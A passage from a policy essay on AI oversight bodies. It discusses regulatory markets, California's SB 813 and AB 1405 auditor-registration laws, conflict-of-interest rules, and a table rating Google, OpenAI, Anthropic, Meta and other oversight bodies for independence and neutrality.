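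Giving entrants seats on the board makes it harder for incumbents to tailor the rules to their own products. But entrants have interests too, and may vote for weaker rules or against a particular competitor. Both groups should probably help write the standards but take no part in deciding individual cases.

Expiry dates force someone to ask whether an old rule still does any good. A test written for the models of 2026 could be useless by 2029 and still cost every newcomer money. But each expiry also gives lobbyists a chance to end a rule that works. Legislators could require a published review of a rule's effects on safety and competition well before it lapsed.

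Combining safety and competition in a single agency is one way to make someone responsible for neutrality. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, propose a new expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect data. They argue that rules for a few frontier companies will be incomplete if the government ignores the cloud, search and app-store markets that AI depends on. An agency with both jobs would at least notice when a safety rule protected an incumbent, though its officials might also approve a risky model because they wanted another competitor in the market.

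### Regulatory markets and California's new laws

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose making regulators compete. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise them and could withdraw their licences.

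Private regulators could attract technical staff and change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law, but companies would prefer lenient ones. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent leniency by checking results, but serious AI accidents are rare. Suppose a strict regulator's client has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year and a lax regulator's client has a 5% chance. The lax regulator's client would still have a 77% chance of a clean record after five years. The government would need something like Gujarat's repeat measurements to tell the two regulators apart.

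Several American proposals use a version of this model. According to AI Frontiers, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which a state department can approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

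California's SB 813 changed substantially before it became law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave developers immunity from civil claims for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a later version with a state commission and independent verification organisations, and names Fathom as the bill's source. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026, although AI Frontiers counted it as a failure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day.

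The final laws are more modest than a regulatory market. They regulate who may sell audits but don't require any developer to have one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. AB 1405 requires auditors who check whether an AI company's controls comply with California law to register with a state agency. This requirement was due to start in January 2029, but an executive order later in September brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors can also seek a higher, voluntary credential as independent verification organisations. Having an audit may make it easier for a developer to limit its liability for harm.

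Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or take a job if a financial or other interest would likely impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying the state can't expect industry to "simply grade its own homework".

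| | Regulatory markets | California's laws | Gujarat's reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company have a review? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The company, from a licensed list | Presumably the company, since it decides whether to have an audit | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The company | Presumably the company | A central pool |
| Who checks the reviewer? | The government, by results | The state, through registration and conflict-of-interest rules | Engineering colleges, by measuring again |

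California's rules look more like Gujarat's old system than its reform. They exclude auditors with obvious conflicts of interest but apparently leave the largest conflict in place, since a client can hire a different auditor next year. They are still better than no rules, and the registration requirements seem light enough for new auditors to enter the market. Because audits are voluntary, the laws also impose no direct cost on small developers. But if audits reduce liability in practice, companies that can afford them will have an advantage in court, which is one way to build what the CDT paper calls "regulatory moats".

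Mondaq reports that the state may go further under the executive order, with verification organisations placed inside frontier companies and a government-verified "kill switch" for AI.

### What each safeguard costs

The people who best understand frontier models have mostly worked for the companies that build them. A review body may be easy to fool if it excludes them all, but may adopt the industry's view of what counts as normal if it welcomes them. California's 12-month rule is a compromise, though 12 months may be too short, because friendships and hopes of returning can last longer. It seems wiser to be strict about shares and future jobs than about past experience, since a former employee who has sold her shares still knows where to look for problems.

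Publication conflicts with security when a report explains exactly how a model broke into a network, because others could learn to do the same. But the developer shouldn't have the final say on what to remove, because its lawyers may mistake embarrassing passages for dangerous ones. An outside official with the right clearance could make the cuts and publish the number of them, with a general reason for each.

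Reviewers whom nobody can dismiss may also be wrong for years. Fixed terms limit the damage, and staggering them prevents any one chief executive or president from replacing the whole body at once. Safeguards for independence and neutrality sometimes conflict. For example, a single strong agency can't lose business by being strict, but a developer it treats unfairly has no other reviewer to turn to.

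No single body needs every feature. An essay in Just Security argues for several layers of accountability outside both companies and governments, including oversight boards, watchdog groups, academic laboratories and councils of users. A captured auditor would do less harm if a university could test the same model and publish different findings. But several weak bodies might provide very little oversight if each assumed that another was doing the difficult work.

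### Six bodies on both tests

The ratings below are judgements, and some would change if more documents became public. The independence rating depends on who appoints, pays and can remove the reviewers, what the reviewers can see, and whether anyone has to obey them. The neutrality rating depends on how the body affects other developers.

Four of the six bodies have authority over only one company, so they can't burden its rivals, and this makes them fairly neutral by default. Their approval could still help their sponsor win customers, and the developer's staff would keep access to any model that a body decided to withhold. Neutrality matters most for the Accord and Hassabis's proposal, which could affect the whole industry, but it is also their least settled feature.

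| Body | Independence from the company reviewed | Neutrality towards rivals | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2019 council | Weak. Google chose the members, could ignore their advice and closed the council within days | Fairly good, but untested. It covered only Google's work and never met | What Google would have shown the members |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Partial. It can halt releases, but in September 2026 all its members except the chair also sat on the company's board | Fairly good. It sets no rules for others | Which models it delayed and for how long, and whether it has its own staff |
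| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Partial. Trustees choose their successors and some directors, but stockholders may be able to override them | Fairly good. It sets no rules for others | The trust agreement, still unpublished in early October 2026 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Fairly strong on individual posts, weak on policy. It has advance funding and publishes its reasons, but Meta appoints the trustees who manage the money | Fairly good. It covers only Meta's platforms | How many of the recommendations Meta accepted were changes it had already planned |
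| The White House Accord's audits | Weak. Each company picks its own auditor, and nobody can enforce the promises in court | Unclear. Outsiders have no duties yet, but the signatories plan to develop standards together | The audit findings, unless a company chooses to publish them |
| Hassabis's proposed standards body | Unclear. He wants federal oversight and independent experts, but most of the money would come from industry | Mixed. He would exempt start-ups' less capable models, but leading developers would help to write the first tests | How many seats each group would have, and who would fill them |
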